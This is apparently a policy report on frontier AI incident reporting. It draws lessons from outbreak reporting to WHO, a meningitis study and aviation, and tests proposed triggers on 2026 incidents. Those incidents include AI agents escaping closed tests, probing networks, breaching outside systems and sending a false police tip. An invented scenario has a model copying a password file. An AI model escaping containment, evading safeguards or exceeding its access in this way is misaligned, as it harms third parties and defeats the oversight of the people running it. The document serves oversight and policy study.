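The legal steps don't show whether early warnings reduce harm, and the evidence from health records is mixed. China confirmed a new bird flu virus in people on 31 March 2013 and notified WHO the next day. WHO informed every other government that same day. By January 2017, it had posted 166 updates, according to Li and Li. This early notice reached everyone who needed it, although China already had laboratory confirmation. In Ituri, WHO had an early alert on 5 May, but the field investigation that led to confirmation came eight days later. An early notice seems to help only if the recipient responds by starting work.

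### What a false alarm costs

The burden of a false alarm depends mostly on how people respond to it. On 16 May 2026, officials reported that a traveller from Ituri was a case of the new outbreak in Kinshasa, Congo's capital. A second test was negative, and WHO withdrew the case in its first public notice. WHO doesn't estimate the burden, but the response would have required little more than isolating the patient, running another test and perhaps contacting some fellow travellers. Think Global Health reported that Brazil, India and Italy also ruled out suspected cases after negative tests.

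A false alarm in the United States in 1976 cost far more. After a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, health officials feared a pandemic like the one of 1918. Congress provided $135 million for a national vaccination campaign, and more than 40 million people got the vaccine in under three months. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

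The virus reported from Fort Dix was real and new. The harm came from starting mass vaccination when no further outbreak had appeared. Some scientists wanted to stockpile the vaccine and wait, which would have kept most of the protection and avoided most of the harm. An AI authority should likewise match its response to the strength of the evidence. A suspected incident might justify a confidential call to other developers, but probably not an order to shut down a model that millions of people use.

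### A staged notice for the invented case

In the invented Friday-night escape of March 2027, suppose the rule requires a first notice 24 hours after the alert, an update at 72 hours and a full report at 15 days. The monitor raises the alert at 03:00 on Sunday 7 March. This time the outside machines belong to a freight company, and nobody is hurt. The developer might send:

| | 24 hours (Monday 8 March) | 72 hours (Wednesday 10 March) | 15 days (Monday 22 March) |
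|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | Suspected | Suspected | Confirmed |
| What happened | The model left a closed test and sent commands to three unknown addresses | One of the addresses is the developer's own; the other two are still unknown | The model ran commands on two machines at a freight company |
| Chance that an outsider owns any of the machines | 50% | 65% | Certain |
| Chance of damage to an outsider | 10% | 13% | Certain; the model copied a password file |
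| Could other developers have the same flaw? | Unknown | Possibly, as the flaw is in a widely used tool | Yes; the tool's maker has released a fix |
| Action so far | Test stopped, logs saved | Tool's maker told | Passwords changed, test environment rebuilt |
| Help wanted | Identify the owners of the addresses | Same | None |

The developer can write the first notice without knowing why the model escaped or whether the law's definition applies. It estimates a 10% chance of damage, based on a 50% chance that the machines belong to an outsider and a 20% chance that, if so, the commands did damage. If the notice gives the two figures separately, officials can see what to investigate first. Identifying the owner of the addresses would resolve the larger uncertainty, and the owner could then check for damage.

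The security team reaches its conclusion at 15:00 on Wednesday, twelve hours after the second notice. The developer should call the freight company and raise the grade to "probable" the same day, without waiting for the 15-day report. Each deadline is the latest time for a notice, and the developer should send important news between deadlines.

Officials need many notices to check whether a developer's probability estimates are accurate. If a developer correctly puts the chance of damage at 20% in each of ten notices, about two of the events should turn out to have caused damage, but there is still an 11% chance that none did. With 50 such notices, the expected number is ten, and a count of two or three would be a clear sign of poor estimates. Frontier developers may not file that many for years, so officials should also ask for the evidence behind each estimate.

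The second notice corrects the first, because one of the three unknown addresses turned out to be the developer's own. The developer should keep the original wording, mark what has changed and explain why. It should send the correction to everyone who received the first notice, including any companies the authority warned. An honest mistake in an early notice shouldn't lead to a penalty, because lawyers will then hold back notices until they are certain of every line.

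**Withdrawals.** Suppose the other two addresses turn out to belong to a testing partner that had agreed to the exercise. The developer can withdraw its warning about an outsider, citing the partner's confirmation as evidence. But the model still left a closed environment, so the developer should downgrade the event to a near miss rather than withdraw the whole notice. Withdrawing it all would make sense if the "internet" turned out to be a simulation inside the test. A search that finds no damage isn't enough, for the same reason that a negative Ebola test wasn't enough in Ituri.

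### Whether early notices distract from containment

Under the preamble to the NIS2 directive, an early warning should contain only necessary information, and governments should make sure that reporting doesn't draw resources away from handling the incident. These provisions address an objection companies can raise, that the first day of an incident is the worst time for paperwork because the people who understand the problem are busy fixing it.

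The objection is weak for a short notice. If eight people each spend twelve hours on containment during the first day, they work 96 hours in total. A notice like the first one above might take one person two hours, or about 2% of that time, and the writer needn't be one of the eight. The notice can also save time if the authority helps to find the owner of the machines.

This objection is stronger against overlapping laws. The same event could require separate reports to California, New York, two Illinois agencies and the EU's AI Office. At two hours each, the reports would take ten hours, not counting the time lawyers spend comparing the definitions or the time spent answering officials' questions. The authorities could fix much of this by accepting one form and naming one official to ask the follow-up questions.

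Practice should also help. WHO's Western Pacific office runs regular exercises in which focal points must notify it of an invented outbreak within a set time. Li and Li report that 5 focal points met the deadline in 2011 and 21 in 2015, although the scenarios differed. A developer could run a similar drill in an afternoon, using an old alert from its own logs.

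## Why events go unreported

A short early notice is easy to write, but an organisation that would rather keep quiet may not send it. The evidence on why organisations keep quiet comes from a natural experiment in Africa, surveys of people who file reports, and the legal record of what happened to AI developers after they disclosed incidents. None of this evidence measures unreported events directly, because an event that nobody reports or discovers leaves no record.

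### The price of reporting and the price of silence

A simple model is that an organisation stays silent when

cost of reporting > chance of being found out × cost of being found out

Suppose a report would cost a developer $20 million in lost customers, legal fees and lawsuits. If the developer stays silent and is found out, it loses the same $20 million plus a fine of $1 million, California's maximum for a violation. Reporting is then cheaper only if the chance of being found out is above 95%. If the fine is $300 million, the EU's maximum for a company with sales of $10 billion, reporting is cheaper once that chance is above about 6%.

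A developer can also avoid looking, since a company that never reads its logs has nothing to report and owes no fine for silence. It still pays the $20 million if an outsider exposes the event. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

| Fine for silence | Look and report | Look and stay silent | Don't look |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20 | 2.1 | 2 |
| $300 million | 20 | 32 | 2 |

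The larger fine makes reporting cheaper than silence, but it also makes knowing about an event more expensive. Under the small fine, a developer that looks for events can keep quiet, which costs only $0.1 million more than not looking. Under the large fine, it has to report, which costs $18 million more than not looking. A heavy penalty for silence may therefore reduce the number of events that anyone discovers, unless the law also penalises poor monitoring.

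There is some support for the prediction that developers will look less for dangerous behaviour if they must report what they find. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear that a court will see them. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Developers have other reasons to look, though, such as stopping a model before it does worse damage, and few would stop looking altogether.

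Companies that find a problem can argue that they don't have to report it. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers or insisted that the problems had nothing to do with safety. According to Wei and Heim, one of them later recalled cars for the faults it had denied.

Still, legal duties produce reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database because the law requires them to. They also cite a study finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by about 10%.

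Governments face the same calculation when deciding whether to report outbreaks, and some of the costs of reporting are documented. Lencucha and Bandara (2021), in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, argue that withholding information is sometimes a rational response to these costs. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, hotels in China lost 80% of their guests. After Mexico reported swine flu in 2009, its exports of fresh and chilled pork to Japan fell by more than 60%. Even Kenya, far from the West African Ebola outbreak, lost tourists because of it. A country's neighbours may therefore press it to play down an outbreak. AI developers could face similar pressure from competitors who expect one company's disclosure to bring stricter rules for all of them.

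### Meningitis reports from 54 African countries

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) provides the best evidence that governments respond to these incentives. It examines reports of meningitis to WHO before and after two changes, one that increased the disadvantages of reporting and one that rewarded it.

In 1987, meningitis broke out during the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. The next year, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated against it, but the vaccine cost $55, which many could not afford. Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries known to have the disease, so a government that reported an outbreak risked trouble for its own pilgrims. After a large epidemic in 1996, WHO and its partners began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show that weekly cases in a district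 had passed a set threshold, so governments had to report cases to get this help.

Laxminarayan and colleagues recorded whether each of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases in a given year, and measured the yearly change in the share that did. They used measles as a control because neither policy affected the incentive to report it. The table shows how each policy changed the yearly trend, compared with the almost flat trend before 1988.

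| Disease | After the Saudi rules (1989–1995) | After the vaccine offer (1997–2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | −5.0 points a year | +6.2 points a year |
| Measles | −1.6 (not significant) | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Meningitis relative to measles | −3.4 | +6.6 |

A fall of 5.0 percentage points means two or three more countries stopped reporting each year. With measles as the comparison, the fall is only 3.4 points and is significant only at the 10% level, while the rise after the vaccine offer is slightly larger and still clearly significant. The study is therefore better evidence that rewards encourage reporting than that costs discourage it.

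Reporting fell most in countries that could credibly claim to have no cases. Twenty-one of the countries lie in the "meningitis belt", where large epidemics are common. They reported an average of about 1,370 cases a year in 1966–1979, compared with 300 for the other countries. If a country in the belt had suddenly reported no cases, the Saudi government would probably not have believed it. Reporting dropped much more sharply outside the belt, and the total number of reported cases didn't fall significantly, because the countries that stopped reporting had never had many.

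Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that an observational study can't prove causality. They can't see how many outbreaks happened, so a fall in reports could partly be a fall in disease. They argue that if vaccination had prevented outbreaks, reporting should have dropped in the worst-affected countries too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a country with five cases can drop to zero far more easily than one with thousands. The number of reporting countries also peaked in the outbreak year of 1987, so some decline was likely anyway. WHO introduced a standard method for reporting meningitis at about the same time as the vaccine offer, which could explain part of the rise. However, the method should have helped most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside it.

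If the finding applies to AI, a lack of reports will be least reliable in places where nobody expects an incident and no outsider can see one. A developer's internal tests fit that description well. A company whose public chatbot misbehaves in front of millions of users is more like a country in the meningitis belt.

### What the people who report say

Events also go unreported for reasons other than cost. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) asked the offices that notify WHO what affects how promptly they do so. Offices in 121 of 196 countries responded in October and November 2019, just before Covid-19.

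| Factor | Share of focal points |
|---|---|
| Concern about how WHO will use the information | 53% |
| Uncertainty over how to report an event | 53% |
| Confidentiality of reports to WHO | 45% |
| Lack of authority to notify WHO | 41% |
| Political challenges | 41% |
| Damage to the country's image | 40% |
| Too little money | 34% |
| Damage to tourism or trade | 33% |
| Too few staff | 31% |
| Weak surveillance | 31% |

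Uncertainty over how to report ranks well above fear of losing trade or tourism as a reason for not reporting. A clear form and a telephone number could reduce that uncertainty at almost no cost. Lack of authority is harder to fix. More than 35% of the offices needed clearance from other ministries before they could notify WHO. Lencucha and Bandara recount a similar problem that delayed news of SARS in China, where a report marked "top secret" reportedly waited three days because nobody with permission to open it was available.

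These answers probably understate deliberate silence. Only 5% of focal points said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". That is hard to reconcile with the 40% who worried about their country's image. Packer and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have given the answers they thought they should, even though the survey was anonymous. The countries that didn't reply may also be worse at reporting. And a focal point can't know about an outbreak that another ministry hasn't disclosed.

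No comparable survey of AI developers' staff seems to exist. Researchers could run one cheaply, asking engineers whether they know what counts as an incident, whom they would tell, and who could stop a report from leaving the company. If most don't know whom to tell, larger fines on companies will do little good until they train their staff.

### Who revealed the AI incidents

The public record of 2026 allows a rough test of the silence model, because developers could have kept quiet about only some of the cases in it.

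| Incident | Who made it public | Could the developer have kept it quiet? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No, the victim was already investigating |
| German wiki | Reuters | Yes, for some weeks |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Anthropic | Probably, since the two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed |
| Anthropic's January intrusion | Anthropic | Perhaps not, as it turned up during preparations for an outside review |
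| Philadelphia tip | The police, after Anthropic told them | Probably, since a spam filter had caught the tip |
| UK institute's test | The institute | No, the institute ran the test |

OpenAI's record fits the model fairly well. It quickly admitted the breach that Hugging Face was investigating, but said nothing publicly about the wiki until journalists found it. Anthropic's record fits less well, since it disclosed intrusions that might otherwise never have become public. It may have expected to lose less by disclosing after OpenAI had already taken most of the bad publicity. Its testing partner also had to know, which made a leak more likely. Or its managers may have thought the victims deserved to be told, a motive the model leaves out.

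### What followed disclosure

Disclosure brought both companies a series of official demands, and it brought OpenAI a lawsuit.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Fifteen states demand answers from OpenAI |
| September | California's attorney general announces an investigation of OpenAI and serves a subpoena on the 30th |
| October | The EU's AI Office is reported to have sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic |
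| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| December, or possibly January 2027 | The European Commission may open formal investigations of both companies |

The states' letter came within weeks of OpenAI's first statement. The coalition alleges that OpenAI's experimental model ran without adequate safeguards or oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported the announcement in August.

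According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's lawsuit relies on the state's general law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about how closely it watched them. These claims remain unproven. Because the lawsuit doesn't rest on SB 53 or require a breach of its reporting rules, a developer that fully complies with SB 53 can still face a case like this one.

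The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, about two-thirds of the cases OpenAI knew about were not public. Many of these may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have reported some to authorities privately. Still, the state investigation produced the only available estimate of how much a frontier developer leaves out of its public accounts.

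The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A company under investigation has good reason to disclose as little as possible, because whatever it hands over may help the other side. OpenAI had already published an account of its missed warnings in August, and the complaint now alleges that it ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. Other developers' lawyers will probably notice how closely the allegation matches OpenAI's own account.

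The potential cost of the case to OpenAI is unclear. The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. It also wants any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to only $400,000. If it counted each customer whom OpenAI misled, they could be enormous.

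The EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. By early December, the Commission was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, notes that legal experts doubt whether the AI Act covers incidents during testing. The Commission might instead treat them as failures to assess risk. Both companies could be fined, though it is unclear whether the Act applies.

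### Whether this deters reporting

The consequences of OpenAI's disclosure are hard to separate from those of the attack itself. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's investigation followed the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI said anything. If OpenAI had kept quiet and investigators had traced the agents back to it, the lawsuit would probably have been worse.

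The planned EU investigation of Anthropic is a clearer case of a company facing consequences for its honesty. The AI Office might never have learned of the break-in if Anthropic hadn't announced it. A regulator can hardly ignore an admitted break-in, and an investigation isn't a fine. But another developer that finds a similar intrusion in its logs now knows that telling the public may bring an investigation.

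There is no good evidence yet on whether developers have become more secretive as a result. Anthropic disclosed further incidents in September and October, after the states had written to OpenAI, which suggests that official attention to one company didn't stop the other from disclosing. But this evidence covers only two companies over a few months, and it wouldn't reveal a developer that had decided to keep quiet.

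A better test would copy the meningitis study. Researchers could count how many incidents each developer reported before and after the California lawsuit, using the developer's reports of ordinary software flaws as the control, as Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles. If incident reports fell but reports of software flaws didn't, that would suggest the lawsuit deterred reporting. Researchers would also need to know how many alerts each company's monitors raised, to tell whether the company was withholding reports, its models were behaving better, or it wasn't looking for incidents.

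### Safe harbours and negligence

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a report made in good faith will not be used, or not fully used, against the reporter. Kolt and colleagues propose one for AI, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Actual reporting may increase less than these answers suggest.

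In the invented example, suppose legal costs make up $12 million of the $20 million cost of reporting, and a safe harbour removes them. Reporting would then cost $8 million, and the developer would save money by reporting if its chance of being found out was above 38%, down from 95%. But a developer with a 10% chance of being found out would still keep quiet.

The main objection to immunity is that it would protect negligent companies. A company could run a reckless test, file a report when it went wrong and escape the consequences, while its victims paid for the damage. This is a strong objection to a safe harbour that forgives the event itself, but a much weaker one to a safe harbour that only keeps the report out of court, because a prosecutor could still build a case from logs, witnesses and the victim's evidence.

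Aviation rules show how to limit the protection further. The US aviation regulator generally can't punish pilots using the confidential reports they send to NASA. But the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and a pilot escapes a penalty only for an inadvertent violation reported within ten days. An AI law could similarly protect prompt reports of near misses and exclude events that injured someone or that the developer had knowingly risked. Under that rule, OpenAI could have safely reported its agents' unauthorised message board in June. Its claim to protection would have been weaker for the attack that followed, because it had restarted its tests two days after finding the compromised internal service.

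A safe harbour protects a developer only from the authorities it binds. California could promise not to use a report against the developer that filed it, but other states, the European Commission or a private plaintiff still could. For a developer that operates in many jurisdictions, a promise from a single state may remove only a small part of the legal risk. The White House task force's proposal of 12 months' flexibility is addressed to federal agencies, so it wouldn't have prevented California's lawsuit.

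### Confidential channels for near misses

NASA's reporting channel for aviation staff has received more than two million reports since 1975, an average of over 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim credit its success to limits on punishment, the removal of names from reports and the regulator involving the industry early in the design. An agency that doesn't regulate also has less reason to discourage reports than a regulator, which may worry that a large number of them will make its own work look bad.

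But aviation's approach doesn't transfer easily. The US rail regulator set up a similar channel, also run by NASA, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it didn't work. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of aviation's other voluntary schemes also depend on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

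Confidentiality is also harder to protect. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but there are only a few frontier developers, so a report that describes an unusual test may identify the company that ran it. Kolt and colleagues recognise this problem and would remove names from the versions that other developers and outside experts see, while letting government officials know who sent each report. That protects a developer's reputation among its competitors but does little for a developer that mainly fears the government.

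A reporting channel for individual engineers may be more promising than one for companies. Pilots can report to NASA without their airlines' approval. An engineer who sees agents sharing messages in a supposedly isolated test could likewise report it without asking the company's lawyers. However, Wei and Heim cite research showing that people fear reprisals even when a system is anonymous, and in a small team a manager could probably guess who wrote the report.

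### Bonds

Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a bond when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. The bond would put far more money at stake than the state fines, and the authority would already hold it. If all the leading developers paid at once, none would need to worry that competitors were avoiding the risks of disclosure.

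In the invented example, a $100 million bond raises the cost of being found out from $21 million to $121 million. Reporting would then save the developer money if it thought its chance of being found out was above about 17%. But a bond has the same weakness as a fine, because a developer that doesn't look for events has no known events to hide. An authority that receives no reports can't tell whether a developer is safe, secretive or not paying attention. It would have to base the refund on something it can check, such as whether an auditor found unreported events in a random sample of the developer's logs.

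### Whistleblowers and outsiders

Expecting to be found out can also make a developer more honest. Whistleblower protection strengthens that expectation, because employees often know about an event before anyone outside does. SB 53 already protects some employees who speak up. Even when nobody has noticed an event, employees can reveal that nobody reads the logs, so whistleblowing is one of the few remedies that works when a developer isn't looking for events.

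Health officials have long relied on outsiders to learn of outbreaks. Lencucha and Bandara note that a Canadian-founded network that scans the media gave the first alert of SARS, that the non-profit ProMED was among the first to notice the outbreak in Wuhan, and that the charity Médecins Sans Frontières helped spread news of Ebola in Guinea. But outsiders can make mistakes, and reporting can put them at risk. According to Lencucha and Bandara, WHO has had to tell governments which non-governmental sources gave it information, which could expose those sources to punishment. An AI authority should be able to question a developer without naming the person who tipped it off.

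Victims also need to know where to report. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency only 10%. A company that finds strange traffic from an AI agent may likewise complain to the developer but not to the authority.

Greater detection works best alongside a lower cost of reporting. In the invented example, with a $1 million fine, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

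| Remedy | Look and report | Look and stay silent | Don't look |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (10% chance of exposure) | 20 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Safe harbour | 8 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Outsiders expose half of all events | 20 | 10.5 | 10 |
| Both | 8 | 10.5 | 10 |

Both remedies are needed to make looking for events and reporting them the developer's cheapest option. This result depends on the invented costs, and a developer that expected $15 million of reputational damage would still choose not to look. Lawmakers considering a safe harbour should still ask how likely outsiders are to find an event the developer hides. If the chance is close to zero, the safe harbour will mostly benefit companies that would have reported anyway.

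### Help in return for reports

The meningitis study's strongest result came from offering vaccine, close to 30 million doses, to countries that reported. A reward also has an advantage over a fine, because a government has to look for cases before it can claim the vaccine.

A theoretical model suggests that the help needn't offset the whole burden of reporting. *Conflicts of Interest during Contact Investigations* (Sippl-Swezey, Enanoria and Porco, 2014) models three people who may infect one another and must each decide whether to name the others to health officials. Naming someone gets that person treated or isolated sooner, which protects the group, but the person who names them loses some time and privacy. When everyone bears this burden, each person does best by naming nobody, even though all three would be better off if they all cooperated. In the model, offsetting only part of the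 burden was enough to make everyone name all their contacts. Developers with the same faulty test software are in a similar position, since a warning from one mostly benefits the others.

The help has to arrive quickly and reach those who need it, because a government that got little help last time has less reason to report again. Lencucha and Bandara suggest a fund for countries that report outbreaks and then suffer from travel or trade restrictions. They point out that an existing World Bank fund paid out late during Covid-19 and had conditions that some thought too strict. Packer and colleagues found that 30% of focal points that had notified WHO of an event said its support was inadequate or only partly adequate, or weren't sure.

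Information is probably a stronger incentive for a frontier developer to report than the money an authority could offer. The authority could help identify the owner of a machine that a model has attacked, or tell the developer whether others have seen the same fault. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing safety reports only with developers that contribute their own, which would stop companies from benefiting without taking part.

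This rule shouldn't apply to urgent warnings. If a developer that never reports uses the same faulty software as everyone else, withholding the warning would leave the people its model could harm unprotected. An authority could send urgent warnings to every developer and reserve detailed technical analyses for those that report.

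## Proposed triggers and deadlines, tested on the 2026 incidents

Nobody has tested an AI trigger the way researchers tested Annex 2, so lawmakers who want to rewrite these laws have to rely on argument, often from people with something to gain or lose. The proposals are useful because anyone can try their wording on the incidents of 2026. But trying the wording can't show how many reports a new rule would produce or how developers would behave under it.

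### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Most of the proposals would require some reports before anyone suffers harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI is a nonprofit think tank that would never have to file a report, so a broad rule would not burden it.

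Arnold and Llerena wrote for the Institute for Law and AI, a research group in much the same position. They would base reporting on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. An event might qualify because it was unexpected, showed advanced skill in biology or hacking, or revealed a failure of safeguards. Deception or loss of control would be enough for a report, but not necessary. They would also match the trigger to the work involved, so that reports requiring less work cover more kinds of event. This agrees with the rule that the less work a report takes, the lower its threshold can be.

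Arnold and Llerena's test is hard to apply because a developer has to guess what would surprise an official who knows much less about its models. The test could also miss repeated incidents. The Hugging Face breach would clearly have counted, but a fifth breach of the same kind might not, even if it did just as much harm. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency adjust the scope by regulation as understanding improves.

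On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed an earlier California bill and didn't support SB 53 until the governor had signed it. It gives up little by taking its new position, since the proposed trigger fits an incident it had already made public. The trigger also leaves out the earlier compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

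OpenAI may also gain from weaker competition. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, whose company specialises in AI control systems, as warning that the extra expense could protect large developers from smaller rivals. OpenAI reported that stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". California could largely avoid putting smaller developers at a disadvantage by applying the monitoring duty only to developers with revenue above $500 million, as it already does with safety frameworks.

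OpenAI made its request near the end of the session. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described California's definition as narrow.

The Frontier Model Forum represents Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a brief from May, two months before the Hugging Face breach, it called for reportable events to be tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, which governments would develop with advice from the companies that have to report. OpenAI's request goes further because it covers conduct that "could" compromise someone's information, which includes near misses.

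### Two federal bills

Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would create a national duty to report. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has sponsors from both parties and covers audits and safety frameworks as well as incidents. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals only with reporting. The provisions below come from the bills as introduced.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
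|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The states' four categories, but theft of model weights and loss of control count without any injury | Attempts to evade oversight, deceive people or get past safeguards; theft of weights; dangerous capabilities; some near misses |
| Clock start | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Knowledge or reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 7 days, and sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing |
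| Recipient | A new Under Secretary of Commerce; state attorneys general can opt in | Secretary of Commerce |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation for each day | $2 million for each day |
| Use of the report against the developer | No ban in the reporting section | Banned, except to enforce the reporting duty |

The FRONTIER Act's definition is close to the states', but it drops their injury requirement. A developer would have to report the theft of its weights within 72 hours, even if no one had been hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an earlier draft allowed 15 days.

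The bill doesn't define "loss of control". If the term covers agents taking over an internal service, OpenAI's discovery on 5 July would have required a report by 8 July. If it means that nobody can stop the model, OpenAI would have had nothing to report that week, because its staff took the service offline.

Moran's bill allows a week to report rather than three days, but its broader trigger would probably have produced an earlier report. By 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents in a test were probing the network. That looks like an attempt to obtain unauthorised access, so the report would have been due on 4 July, five days before the first action in Hugging Face's timeline.

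The bill exempts behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, but only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act in production. OpenAI could hardly have relied on this exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

The drawback of Moran's trigger is that it sets no minimum severity for attempts to get around safeguards. A developer would arguably have to report a coding agent that tried and failed to open a folder it had no permission to read. The bill also makes some capabilities reportable, including those that could materially help with serious cyberattacks. In August, OpenAI said that its upcoming Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated attacks by itself. OpenAI would probably have to report this even if the model had never misbehaved.

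Its clause on near misses is much narrower. It covers events that would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and only if luck or an outsider, rather than the developer's own safeguards, prevented the harm. An outsider's spam filter stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police, but the clause would not cover it because one false tip is not a serious public danger.

Both bills would also make failing to report more expensive. Suppose the developer in the earlier invented example hides an event for 30 days and risks a $30 million fine on top of $20 million in other costs. Reporting is then cheaper if the developer's chance of being caught is above 40%, compared with 95% under California's $1 million penalty.

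Neither bill seems close to becoming law. The House referred Moran's bill to a committee in June, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed no amendments in July. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported a push for a committee vote in September, with new wording on containing models. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

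Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would require independent evaluators, whom the developers may pay, to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The draft uses the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as the state laws, so this duty would probably not have applied to any of the 2026 incidents. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and suspects that business interests shaped it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company has promised changes.

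### Models that no frontier developer can see

All these rules depend on a developer noticing what its model did. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that this approach won't work for open models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the company that trained the model would have no logs of the attack.

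Matias and Zhang work at the Citizens and Technology Lab, an academic group that could benefit from public spending on independent reporting. They would extend reporting along the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that use it. They would decide which systems to cover based on how independently a system acts, where it operates and which tools it can use, rather than how much computing power was used to train it.

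The 2026 incidents give this argument some support. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip, is one of Anthropic's smaller models and may not meet the state laws' computing threshold. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold and would let officials raise it but not lower it, so the Act could miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department set thresholds based on capability. The U.S. Senate (2026) bill on Senator Mark Warner's website likewise defines frontier models by how well they perform dangerous tasks.

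But a duty on the whole supply chain would be hard to enforce. Matias and Zhang note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Many of the makers are probably too small to have staff who could file a report, and a criminal who releases a worm won't file one. For open models, most useful reports will have to come from victims and the companies that host their computers. It seems more realistic to combine mandatory reports from some companies with voluntary reports and a channel for the public, as CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, proposes.

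*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) treats frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, like civilian nuclear power and aviation. It would require reports only after deployment, so it could have missed the Hugging Face breach, which started in an internal test.

### Short notices and longer investigations

Arnold and Llerena think deadlines could be relaxed for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that the developer can concentrate on repairs. Where fast reporting would get in the way, they would accept a simple notice first and a full report after the event.

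A relaxed deadline makes sense for the full report but not for the first notice, because a month's wait for that notice would have delayed Anthropic's search for its own intrusions by about a month. The simple notice should therefore be the normal first step for serious events.

A case in Australia shows what can happen without a reporting deadline. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

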